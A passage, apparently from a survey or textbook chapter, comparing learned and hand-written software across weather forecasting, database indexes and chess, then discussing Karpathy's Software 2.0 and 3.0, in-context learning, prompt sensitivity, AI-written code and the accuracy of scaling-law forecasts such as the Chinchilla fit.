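| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The learned ensembles did best overall. But a simple correction let the physics ensemble miss as few records as the learned ones, though it also made it predict too many. Much of the uncorrected physics ensemble's problem was that its forecasts were too similar to one another, a much smaller fault than being unable to predict the heat.

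Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, extended the test to temperatures and winds well past the old records. Their four learned ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold at almost every margin and forecast length. For wind, the advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. They also found that changing only the data set used to represent the true weather could reverse the rankings of single forecasts.

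The evidence now favours learned ensembles for extreme heat and, with less confidence, for wind. None of these studies tested AIFS. Its single-forecast version was trained to minimise squared error, as GraphCast was, and probably smooths extremes in a similar way. However, Moldovan and colleagues report one case in which it predicted a record snowfall, on the American Gulf Coast in January 2025, ten days ahead and earlier than IFS did.

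#### The learned model's need for the physics model

AIFS depends on IFS for its training data and every time it runs. A forecast has to start from the current state of the whole atmosphere, which no instrument measures. ECMWF estimates that state by combining around 60 million observations with a recent short forecast from IFS, the physics model. Both systems start from this estimate, which forecasters call the analysis. ECMWF also runs an ensemble version of AIFS operationally. It produces 51 forecasts at a time and also needs an analysis to start from.

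In 2026, ECMWF prepared a new version of IFS that produced a somewhat different analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when the existing AIFS started from the new analysis, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. The new analysis was better by ECMWF's standards, but it differed from the data on which the network had trained, a problem researchers call distribution shift. The team retrained AIFS on trial data from the new version of IFS, which restored its accuracy except for a small loss in the Arctic, where they had little winter data. ECMWF therefore had to switch to the new versions of both systems on the same day, 12 May (ECMWF, 2026).

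ECMWF continues to develop the physics model. According to ECMWF (2026), the May upgrade improved how the model handles sudden, heavy local rain and how it links the atmosphere and ocean. Some researchers are building networks that forecast directly from observations, which might eventually remove the dependence on the physics model. For now, learned networks have replaced the step that carries the weather forward in time, but the hand-written physics still supplies their starting point.

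### Database indexes

A database index finds a record by its key, such as a customer number. The standard design is the B-tree, a tree of sorted lists in which each list narrows the search to a smaller part of the data. With 100 entries in every list, a search can find one key among 100 million in four steps.

Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, pointed out that such an index is already a kind of model, because it takes a key and gives a position in a sorted list. If $F(k)$ is the share of keys that are no larger than $k$, and the list has $N$ entries, then

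$$\text{position} \approx N \times F(k)$$

If customer numbers run from 1 to 100 million without gaps, each number is its own position in the list and the tree is unnecessary. Real keys are less regular, but a fitted curve can still approximate their positions. If the curve is never off by more than 64 places, a binary search of the 128 or so nearest entries takes about seven comparisons, compared with 27 for the whole list.

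The team's first attempt, a small neural network running in standard software, took about 80,000 nanoseconds per look-up, compared with about 300 for a B-tree. They got good results from a hierarchy of much simpler models instead of deep learning. The model at the top picks one of thousands at the bottom, which is often just a straight line. *Software 2.0* cited the outcome, look-ups up to 70% faster than B-trees with a tenth of the memory, as an early sign of change in databases.

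Later tests supported the claim within limits. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) compared three learned indexes with well-tuned conventional ones on four real data sets. The learned indexes could outperform the conventional ones when the data was held in memory, in one dense list, and did not change. Kraska co-wrote that paper, so it was not an independent check. An independent study, *Updatable Learned Indexes Meet Disk-Resident DBMS* (Lan, Bao and colleagues, 2023), tested four learned indexes on data that was stored on disk and could change. Some beat the B-tree on particular workloads, such as only reading or only writing, but the B-tree did well across the full range of workloads.

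A learned index is awkward to update because a new key near the start of the list moves every later key along by one, which makes the fitted curve slightly wrong for all of them. The designer has to leave gaps in the list or refit parts of the model. A B-tree only has to adjust the few lists on the path to the new key.

Learning has replaced less in database indexing than in the other four cases. Google engineers built a learned index into Bigtable, one of the company's large databases, and reported faster reads in *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020), but it is unclear whether Google uses the index routinely. PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite, which run a large share of the world's databases, still use B-trees by default.

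### Chess

For decades, chess programs combined a fast search through possible moves with an evaluation, a formula that scored the positions the search reached. In Stockfish, the strongest conventional program of the 2010s, people wrote the evaluation's terms, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and automated test games helped tune their weights. Samuel's checkers program had divided the work between people and machine in the same way.

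AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, used a deep network instead of a hand-written function to evaluate chess positions. The network also guided the search towards promising moves. People supplied the rules of chess and the search procedure, and the network learned the rest by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while the chess engine Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero nevertheless won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72.

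Critics objected that Stockfish had played with too little memory and an unusual time limit. DeepMind ran a longer match under conditions closer to a real tournament and published the results in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The same design mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this generality as the surprising part, because game-specific programs had worked well for chess and shogi.

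Stockfish's developers then adopted a learned evaluation but kept their search. In 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small network called NNUE, a type that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. It had about ten million weights, most of them in the first layer, whose inputs record where each piece stands in relation to the king. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program can adjust the layer's previous sums instead of recomputing them. This made the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside a search of many millions of positions a second. In tests against Stockfish 11, the new version won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost.

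The network had learned from millions of positions that Stockfish itself had scored by searching ahead, much as AIFS learned from the output of a physics model. The hand-written evaluation remained as a fallback for a few years, until the developers removed it in version 16.1 in 2024. The search is still conventional code. With this combination, Stockfish has won most seasons of the leading computer chess championship since 2020, often against Leela Chess Zero. Leela, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, relies more on its network and searches far fewer positions.

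### When learning wins

*Software 2.0* predicted that learning would take over wherever people can test a program easily and often but find the algorithm hard to design. The five cases broadly support this, though they did not all meet the same conditions.

All five had plenty of examples, from very different sources. People labelled the ImageNet photographs one by one, at considerable expense. Translators had produced millions of paired sentences for other reasons. A chess program can generate as many games as its developers' computing budget allows, because the rules determine who won. Scoring was also easy in every case. Developers can compare each forecast with the next day's weather and check a predicted position against a database immediately. Watson for Oncology had neither plentiful examples nor an easy way to score its output.

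Learned systems have replaced hand-written ones almost completely for images and language, where people's inability to state the rules matters most. Nobody can write down what makes a photograph look like a dog, for example. Chess players could state rules good enough for a program to beat every human champion, but not how much each rule should count in every position. Weather fits the prediction that learning replaces rules people cannot state least well, since physicists have known the main equations for more than a century. Learned weather models replaced hand-written ones because they were faster, and they could also correct for errors in the approximate formulas for clouds and rain. For database indexes, the rule is simple and exact, so learning could only find the same answer faster.

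How much error is acceptable from a learned component depends on the task and the rest of the system. A wrong label on a holiday photograph does little harm. A wrong location from a learned index would be serious, but a short conventional search always follows and finds the right record. Stockfish's network can misjudge a chess position, but the search often exposes the mistake a few moves later. In both the index and Stockfish, a hand-written step catches many of the learned step's errors, so developers can use learning where an unchecked guess would be unacceptable.

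Payment ledgers meet almost none of these conditions. To move £50 from one account to another, the program subtracts 50 from the first and adds 50 to the second, and it must do both or neither. People can state this rule completely in a sentence, so examples would add nothing, and a network trained on them could only approximate it. If the network were right 99.99% of the time, a bank with a million payments a day would have 100 wrong ones to find and reverse, and its accounts would not balance. The hand-written program is also faster, and an auditor can read it.

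Another reason to keep network protocols hand-written is that devices from different makers have to follow the same rules. TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages and email, numbers every byte so that the receiver can put the data in order and request anything missing. A phone and a server can communicate because both follow the same published standard. A neural network trained on recorded traffic would at best learn an approximate version of that standard, which anyone can download. The standard leaves some decisions open, such as how fast to send data when the connection is crowded. Researchers have trained neural networks to make that decision, where a mistake only reduces speed, but Linux still uses a hand-written formula by default.

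Banks use learned models alongside the ledger to detect card fraud. Learning suits this task because nobody can list everything that makes a payment suspicious, customers' complaints provide labelled examples, and a false alarm usually means no more than a text message to the customer. The model flags suspicious payments, and ordinary code moves the money once the bank approves a payment.

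## Software 2.0, Software 3.0 and the claim of a new paradigm

In his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, claimed that training neural networks was a new way of making software in general. IBM had earlier claimed a new era for Watson, but people had written most of that system by hand. In 2025 Karpathy added Software 3.0, in which the program is a text in plain English and a language model carries it out.

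### Finding a program by search

Karpathy treats all possible programs as points in a space. A programmer picks one point by writing each line of code. In Software 2.0, people state a goal, such as matching a set of labelled examples or winning at Go, and choose an architecture, which limits the search to one region of the space. Training then searches that region by gradient descent, which works because a small change to a weight changes the program only slightly, whereas a small edit to C++ code often stops it from running.

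In the essay's account, training compiles data and an architecture into a program, so programmers' work changes too. Karpathy expected most programmers to collect, clean and label data, while a few maintained the training code and the tools. When a network failed on a rare case, the team would add labelled examples of that case instead of writing an instruction. He asked who would build the editors and shared repositories for this work. Hugging Face, a website where developers publish datasets and trained models, now provides much of what he wanted from the repositories.

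The analogy is weak on one point, because a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code and training has no equivalent requirement. If a compiled program behaves differently from its source code, the compiler has a bug. The counting and comparing networks for exclusive-or fitted the same four examples but disagreed on another input, and neither was the result of faulty training. In this respect a dataset is closer to a set of tests than to source code.

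Some of the benefits that Karpathy listed concern engineering. A network is easy to move between machines, since any computer that can multiply matrices can run it. Karpathy wrote that developers can also double its speed, with slightly worse results, by removing half of the channels (roughly, the units in each layer) and retraining it. The gain may be even larger, because halving both the inputs and the outputs of a layer leaves a quarter of the multiplications. Few C++ programs can trade quality for speed so simply. Developers can also join two separately trained networks and continue training them as one, so that each adapts to the other, whereas ordinary modules communicate through fixed interfaces. But the most important benefit for Karpathy was that networks gave better results for images, video and sound than any code people could write.

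He conceded several limits. People would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate one they didn't. Networks could fail silently, for example by absorbing a bias from their training data. They were also vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer.

Boykis (2017), an early critic, thought that he had left out most of the work. *Data ex machina* divides building a neural network into data collection, data cleaning, feature selection, network design, training and evaluation, and argues that the computer could take over only design and training. Boykis had worked on a project in which engineers moved log data to a new database to handle the volume. The analysts then waited a long time before they could query it, and no neural network would have helped them.

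Boykis was right about the amount of human work, although the division of labour between people and networks has turned out somewhat differently. Deep networks took over most feature selection, while people still do most of the network design. Karpathy had also said that data work would become the main job, so the two disagree mainly over whether that job is programming. Boykis thought it was misleading to call it a replacement for programming because it required so much ordinary code and judgement.

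In *Verifiability*, which Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog that November, Karpathy later gave a shorter rule for where learning would succeed: Software 1.0 automates what people can specify, and Software 2.0 automates what they can verify. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic score. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions, but business strategy does not.

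O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* welcomes the rule but warns that verification might prove harder than training. The warning applies even to programming, where tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. Karpathy himself has since qualified the rule, saying that a model's strengths also depend on which tasks its developers chose to train it on. He suspects that GPT-4 improved at chess partly because its training data contained much more chess.

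### A prompt as a program

Karpathy (2025), in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, called language models a new kind of computer, which people program in English. In ordinary use a model's weights are frozen, so its users can change only the text it receives. If $W$ stands for the weights, $p$ for the prompt and $x$ for a new input, the model computes

$$y = f_W(p, x)$$

With $W$ and $p$ fixed, this is a function of $x$ alone, and a different prompt gives a different function. Similarly, a Python interpreter is one fixed program that reads and runs other programs.

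Suppose a shop wants to sort its complaints and gives a model these four lines:

- The zip broke after a week: Q
- My parcel never came: D
- You charged me twice: B
- The courier left it out in the rain:

A capable model will almost certainly continue with D. The prompt doesn't explain that the letters stand for quality, delivery and billing, and the shop may have invented the code that morning. If the second line had ended in K, the answer would be K. The older approach would have required a few hundred labelled complaints and a training run.

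Researchers call this in-context learning. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made it widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. In one test, the model had to recover words that had random punctuation and spaces inserted between their letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100 examples. But it restored less than 1% of words spelled backwards, however many examples it saw. Examples can help a model do something it is already able to do, but in this test they did not give it an ability it lacked.

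Karpathy (2026) argues that prompts can replace whole programs. His *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which an AI model wrote from a public interview and he then checked, gives two examples. The first is the installer for OpenClaw, an agent program. Installers are usually scripts, which grow long and fragile as programmers add conditions for each kind of computer. OpenClaw's was a block of text that users pasted into an agent they already had. The agent examined the computer, ran the necessary commands and dealt with errors as they came up. This suits a job that runs once and whose result is easy to check. It would be much less suitable for a nightly payroll, because the agent might do the job differently each night.

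His second example is MenuGen, an app he had built that read the names of the dishes in a photograph of a restaurant menu and displayed a generated picture of each. He later saw someone give the photograph to Google's Gemini model and ask it to draw the dishes onto the menu, which it did in one step. Karpathy concluded that his app "shouldn't exist". The example works well for the part of the app that handled images. However, MenuGen also had accounts and payments, and a person who uses Gemini relies on Google's accounts and payments instead, which run on conventional code.

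### How a model uses examples

Part of the explanation is a simple copying mechanism. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Some heads looked back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raised the probability of whatever had followed it. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" once, these heads make "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". They formed during a short period of training in which the models also became much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models damaged that ability, but for larger models the evidence was only correlational. The courier complaint requires more than literal copying, since its words don't match those of the earlier delivery complaint, but Olsson and colleagues also found heads that matched similar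 rather than identical items.

Researchers have also tested whether models learn from the examples in a prompt or only use them to recognise a familiar task. Sewon Min and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Across 12 models, accuracy on standard classification tasks hardly fell. The examples still helped by showing the format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect. Jerry Wei and colleagues, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), reversed every label, so that positive film reviews were marked negative. Small models largely ignored the reversal, while large ones followed it. Large models can therefore pick up a rule from a prompt even when it contradicts their training.

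In very small models, researchers have worked out how attention could do the same job as a step of training. Take the one-weight model $y = wx$ again, starting at $w = 0$. One step of gradient descent on the examples $(x_i, y_i)$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

A simplified attention layer can compute the right-hand side directly. It compares the new input with each earlier input by multiplying the two, then adds up the earlier outputs, each scaled by its product. With the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, a step size of 0.1 and a new input of 3, the result is $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$. The model gave the same prediction after its first training update, but the attention layer produces it without changing any weights.

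*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, showed that small transformers trained on problems of this kind closely matched the formula, and that deeper ones behaved as if they took several steps. Large language models may not work this way. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared the two processes in a real language model and found that they reacted differently to the order of the examples, among other things. Nobody yet has a complete account of how a large model turns a prompt into a procedure.

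### How much the wording matters

A Python interpreter applies published rules to each line and rejects a program that breaks them, whereas a language model accepts any text, and its design doesn't ensure that two prompts with the same meaning will have the same effect. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), Yao Lu and colleagues gave models the same few examples in every possible order. On some tasks, accuracy ranged from near the state of the art to little better than guessing, depending on the order. An order that worked well for one model didn't necessarily work well for another.

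Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed even less in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), varying only a prompt's layout, such as the spacing, the capital letters and the mark between a question and its answer. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of a model with 13 billion weights differed by 76 percentage points between layouts. Typical differences were much smaller.

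Some of this fragility came from the tests. Andong Hua and colleagues, in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), pointed out that many evaluations accept an answer only in one exact form, so a model's score drops when a prompt leads it to phrase a correct answer differently. When another model judged whether the answers were right in substance, results varied much less from prompt to prompt. Current models have also had far more training in following instructions than those that Lu and Sclar tested. Layout is probably a minor problem for a leading model now, but ambiguity is a more lasting one, because an English instruction can have several reasonable readings and the model will choose one but may not report which.

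An instruction in a prompt also works only to the extent that the model tends to follow it. Sheldrake and Scheffler (2026) report in *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contains prompts telling the model to "report outcomes faithfully" and to take care not to introduce security flaws. They consider relying on such instructions close to magical thinking and promote their own programming platform as the remedy. This is uncharitable, since the instructions do change what models do. But they can only make a forbidden action less likely, whereas a conventional program can make it impossible.

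### Models that write ordinary code

In 2017 Karpathy expected neural network weights to replace code. He did not foresee that the networks would also write large amounts of Python and C++. A model can do many tasks directly, without writing a program, but for repeated work this wastes a lot of computation. Suppose a company wants to tidy a million customer records of 50 tokens each. At 16 billion operations per token, the 8-billion-weight Llama model would need about $8 \times 10^{17}$ operations to rewrite every record. Writing a 500-token script instead takes about $8 \times 10^{12}$, a hundred thousand times fewer, and running the script adds little. The script also applies the same rule to every record, and a person can read it before it runs.

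Karpathy says that coding agents became reliable enough in December 2025 for him to stop correcting most of their work. Companies' own figures also show rapid change. Trencseni (2025) recalled in *Karpathy* that Google had put the AI-generated share of its code at 25% nine months earlier. In April 2026 Google's figure was 75%. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

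Both companies sell these models, and nobody outside has checked their numbers. The shares are also a poor measure of total output. A model's share is 80% if engineers write as much code as before and the model adds four times that amount, which makes total output five times as large, but it is also 80% if total output stays the same and engineers write a fifth of what they used to.

The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. MIT Sloan reported the findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

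A gap of this size is what one would expect if writing code is only part of making a product. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

A rise of 180% means $s = 2.8$. If writing code took 36% of the effort behind each release, the formula gives 1.3, or 30% more releases. The remaining 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) makes the same point using a distinction from the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Brooks argued in 1987 that no single tool could remove the essential difficulty of software, which is working out what a complex system should do. AI tools remove much of the typing and look-up around that difficulty, but by making plausible code easier to produce, they also increase how much code someone has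 to check.

A less gloomy explanation is that some of the new code may be useful without appearing in a release. In a June 2026 comment that Willison quotes, Karpathy says his own demand for software has grown, and mentions single-use apps, visualisations and much larger sets of tests. None of these would add to a count of releases or downloads. Coding activity is also a poor measure of work, since an agent may save many small changes where a person would have saved one.

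Checking is especially important for mistakes that look reasonable. The payment code an agent wrote for MenuGen matched customers to their accounts by email address. The code was tidy and would have worked in a simple test, but people often pay with one address and log in with another, so some would have paid and received nothing.

Errors like this can accumulate. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) reports results from EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents develop a program through a long series of changes, each building on the last. Across 12 models, agents that scored above 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% in this setting. Newer models may do better, but high scores on isolated tasks are weak evidence of how agents will perform on long projects.

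### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a broader historical argument for learned systems in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that AI researchers repeatedly try to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes their programs. The lesson is bitter because researchers find the losing approach more satisfying. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation and recommended search and learning, two methods that keep improving as more computation becomes available.

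Sutton's claim differs from Karpathy's, though people often cite the two together. It covers search as well as learning, and search can be entirely hand-written. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on an enormous search and on an evaluation function that its engineers built with help from grandmasters. Sutton counts this as a victory for computation, even though the win did not come from learning.

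The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human knowledge had moved rather than disappeared. The image-recognition networks of the time could recognise a cat anywhere in a picture because people had designed the architecture to treat every position alike, and they depended on labels that people had supplied. He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, agreed with much of Sutton's essay but thought it neglected data. He argued that general methods work best when examples are plentiful or a simulator can generate them, but that a model with built-in knowledge of how the data arise will do better when examples are scarce.

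The evidence since then supports Sutton on the direction of change and his critics on how far it goes. Language models have taken over translation, summarisation and other tasks from specialised systems that had much more linguistic knowledge built in. But small pieces of built-in knowledge still have large effects, as ECMWF found when it constrained its weather network to rule out negative rainfall. The lesson is also hard to refute because Sutton predicts which method will eventually win but not when, so a hand-built system that is ahead today never counts against it.

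Sutton is unsure that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also draw on a huge amount of human knowledge in text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models have since moved some way in that direction through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, although they still start from human text.

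### Objections to the word "paradigm"

The word "paradigm" has two relevant meanings. The historian Thomas Kuhn, who popularized it in 1962, used it for the set of model problems and solutions that a scientific community shares, which a new set displaces in a revolution. Robert Floyd borrowed the word for computing in his 1978 Turing Award lecture, *The Paradigms of Programming*, and used it to mean a style of solving problems with programs. Programmers can use several such styles, even in a single project. Much of the argument about Software 2.0 comes from people taking "paradigm" in Kuhn's sense when Floyd's would be enough for the claim.

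A neural network computes nothing that a conventional computer cannot, which is one objection to calling training a new paradigm. Networks run on conventional computers, and somebody could in principle have typed in the weights. Karpathy accepts this when he describes today's networks as "running virtualized on existing computers", although he imagines a future machine in which the network is in charge and the ordinary processor assists it. The same objection would apply to every programming language since the 1950s, because they all end up as the same kinds of machine instruction. People adopted those languages because they changed which programs it was practical to write. By that standard training qualifies too, since in practice nobody could have written GPT-3's 175 billion weights by hand.

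Other critics say that neural networks are one tool among several, the view that Karpathy wrote his essay to rebut. Trencseni, who manages a data science team, wrote in 2025 that his team solved most of its problems with older methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees. Most companies have too little data to train a large network. Trencseni also noted that he had never seen an app rearrange its buttons to suit its user, despite the huge amount of data on app use. These observations are good evidence against the idea that neural networks suit every problem. However, a random forest is also a learned program, so the objection applies more to Karpathy's choice of method than to his claim about learning. Prompting has also weakened the point about data, because a company can now adapt a model with three examples instead of the thousands it once needed.

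Trencseni's other objection is stronger. He pointed out that the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, Microsoft Word and most game code were still hand-written logic. Even AI products contain a great deal of it. According to Sheldrake and Scheffler, Claude Code consists of more than 519,000 lines of TypeScript, a conventional language, around a model that runs elsewhere. Line counts understate the network's role, since its contribution is in its weights, but the early predictions were about replacing traditional software. When O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) recommended Karpathy's essay, it quoted the engineer Pete Warden, who thought that people would overestimate this replacement in the first year and underestimate it over ten. Nearly nine years later, learning has taken over perception and language, while operating systems, browsers and databases remain conventional programs, even if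 a model now writes many of their new lines.

Wang (2025) reports in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* that Karpathy's later talk included a diagram of all three kinds of software existing side by side, though he also said the newest was "eating" the other two. Wang prefers to define Software 3.0 as the combination of code and models, and thinks engineers who combine them have achieved much more than those who only write prompts.

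Cao goes further than Karpathy. He argues that the agent itself is now the software, and that any code it writes is a temporary aid it can discard. His main reason is that complexity grows faster than people can follow. Among $n$ components there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and if each pair may or may not interact, ten components allow $2^{45}$ patterns, or about 35 trillion. Human understanding is roughly fixed, but models improve with more computing power. The arithmetic is correct, but agents have to cope with the same interactions, and the EvoClaw results Cao reports suggest that they lose track of them too.

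The last objection is that purely learned systems may never be reliable enough, so the future belongs to hybrids of learned parts and symbolic ones, meaning explicit rules that a program applies exactly. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued this for many years. AlphaGeometry, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2024, seemed to support his view. Its language model proposed extra lines and points, and a hand-written engine made the deductions. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the previous best program had solved 10. A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language without such an engine, which showed that the symbolic part was not essential for finding proofs.

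Hand-written code still has an advantage in guaranteeing results. In *The Third Restructuring of Software Form*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue for a radical form of Software 3.0, in which models take over interfaces and most business rules. Yet in their example, a factory scheduling system, they give the model only tasks where a mistake is tolerable, such as explaining why an order is late. The database enforces the rule that a machine can do only one operation at a time, and a conventional optimisation program works out the schedule. If advocates of the new paradigm divide the work like this, hand-written code seems likely to keep the jobs where an error is unacceptable.

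In Floyd's sense, learning from data is a new paradigm, and probably the most important since high-level languages. It changed what people write and made possible programs that nobody knew how to write before. Prompting has a weaker claim to being a new paradigm. It lets people with no programming training specify new behaviour, but a prompt has no fixed meaning independent of the model, so its effect can change when the developer replaces the model.

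Kuhn's sense of "paradigm" fits research on vision and language, where deep learning displaced the older methods and changed what researchers regard as a good problem. It does not fit software as a whole, where the most visible effect of learned systems so far has been a large increase in the amount of conventional code.

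## What can be predicted before a system is used

Before training a large language model, developers can forecast its average loss accurately. They can forecast its score on a particular task less reliably, and its answer to a particular question hardly at all. Developers need these forecasts because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. Users also need forecasts so they can know where a system will fail before they rely on it.

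### Average loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and fitted this formula to their final losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

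$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

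The team used its results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the token that actually comes next a probability of $e^{-1.94}$, or about 14%.

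The formula is most useful for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and training data. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so the same amount of computing can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. An earlier model, Gopher, used about as much computing as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, higher than Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should double the training data whenever they double the model's size.

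That conclusion has held up better than the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Part of the difference came from rounding the original $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The rest arose because the original fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best fit.

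| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Both versions of the formula rank Chinchilla ahead of Gopher. Their predictions differ more for the largest model, which is furthest from the data. The published constants give it a loss of 1.81, but under the corrected formula no model of any size could go below 1.82. The published constants also imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla used.

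The early stop had also made the original fit look far too precise. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, an interval as narrow as the published one would have required more than 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check from the same chart and got an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one. The repeat also confirmed the main finding, that weights and data should grow together.

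### Forecasts from small runs

OpenAI used the same approach to forecast the loss of GPT-4, a language model it released in 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the amount of computation, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at any partial results, and tested it on program code that was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the forecast. However, OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, and it claimed to have predicted only "some aspects" of the model's performance.

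A more recent forecast is easier to check because its makers registered it in advance and released the models. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page for one of these models, a scaling law fitted to small runs predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights to within 0.2%. The small runs took 300 times less computing than the large one. At a loss of 2, an error of 0.2% is about 0.004, much smaller than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

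Managers of ordinary software projects have no comparable formula for predicting a finished program's quality to within a fraction of a percent from the number of programmers and the hours they will work. Learned systems are more predictable than ordinary software in their average behaviour.

The forecasts become less accurate the further they extrapolate. If the exponent in a scaling law is off by 0.02, the predicted loss above the floor $E$ will be off by about 5% after a tenfold extrapolation ($10^{0.02} \approx 1.05$) and about 20% after a ten-thousandfold one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that the floor is also an estimate, and that changing the data or the training method can change the whole curve. In tests reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicted the losses of larger runs poorly, and its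 errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

Training data makes prediction particularly difficult because developers now mix sources of different quality and use some of them several times, as Ettinger and colleagues did with the code for Olmo 3. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that conventional scaling laws then tend to predict too low a loss for large models. Its own formula, which accounts for quality and repetition, was fitted to models of up to 1.2 billion weights and predicted loss more accurately for models of up to 7 billion. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives some support to the general method, finding that even models with a few million weights follow scaling laws if researchers tune them rigorously, but it warns against careless extrapolation.

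A careful developer who keeps the training recipe fixed can forecast loss well. But the forecast covers only the stage when the model learns to predict text, and later stages strongly affect how it treats users. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a slightly lower loss could mean better arithmetic or better guesses about punctuation.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

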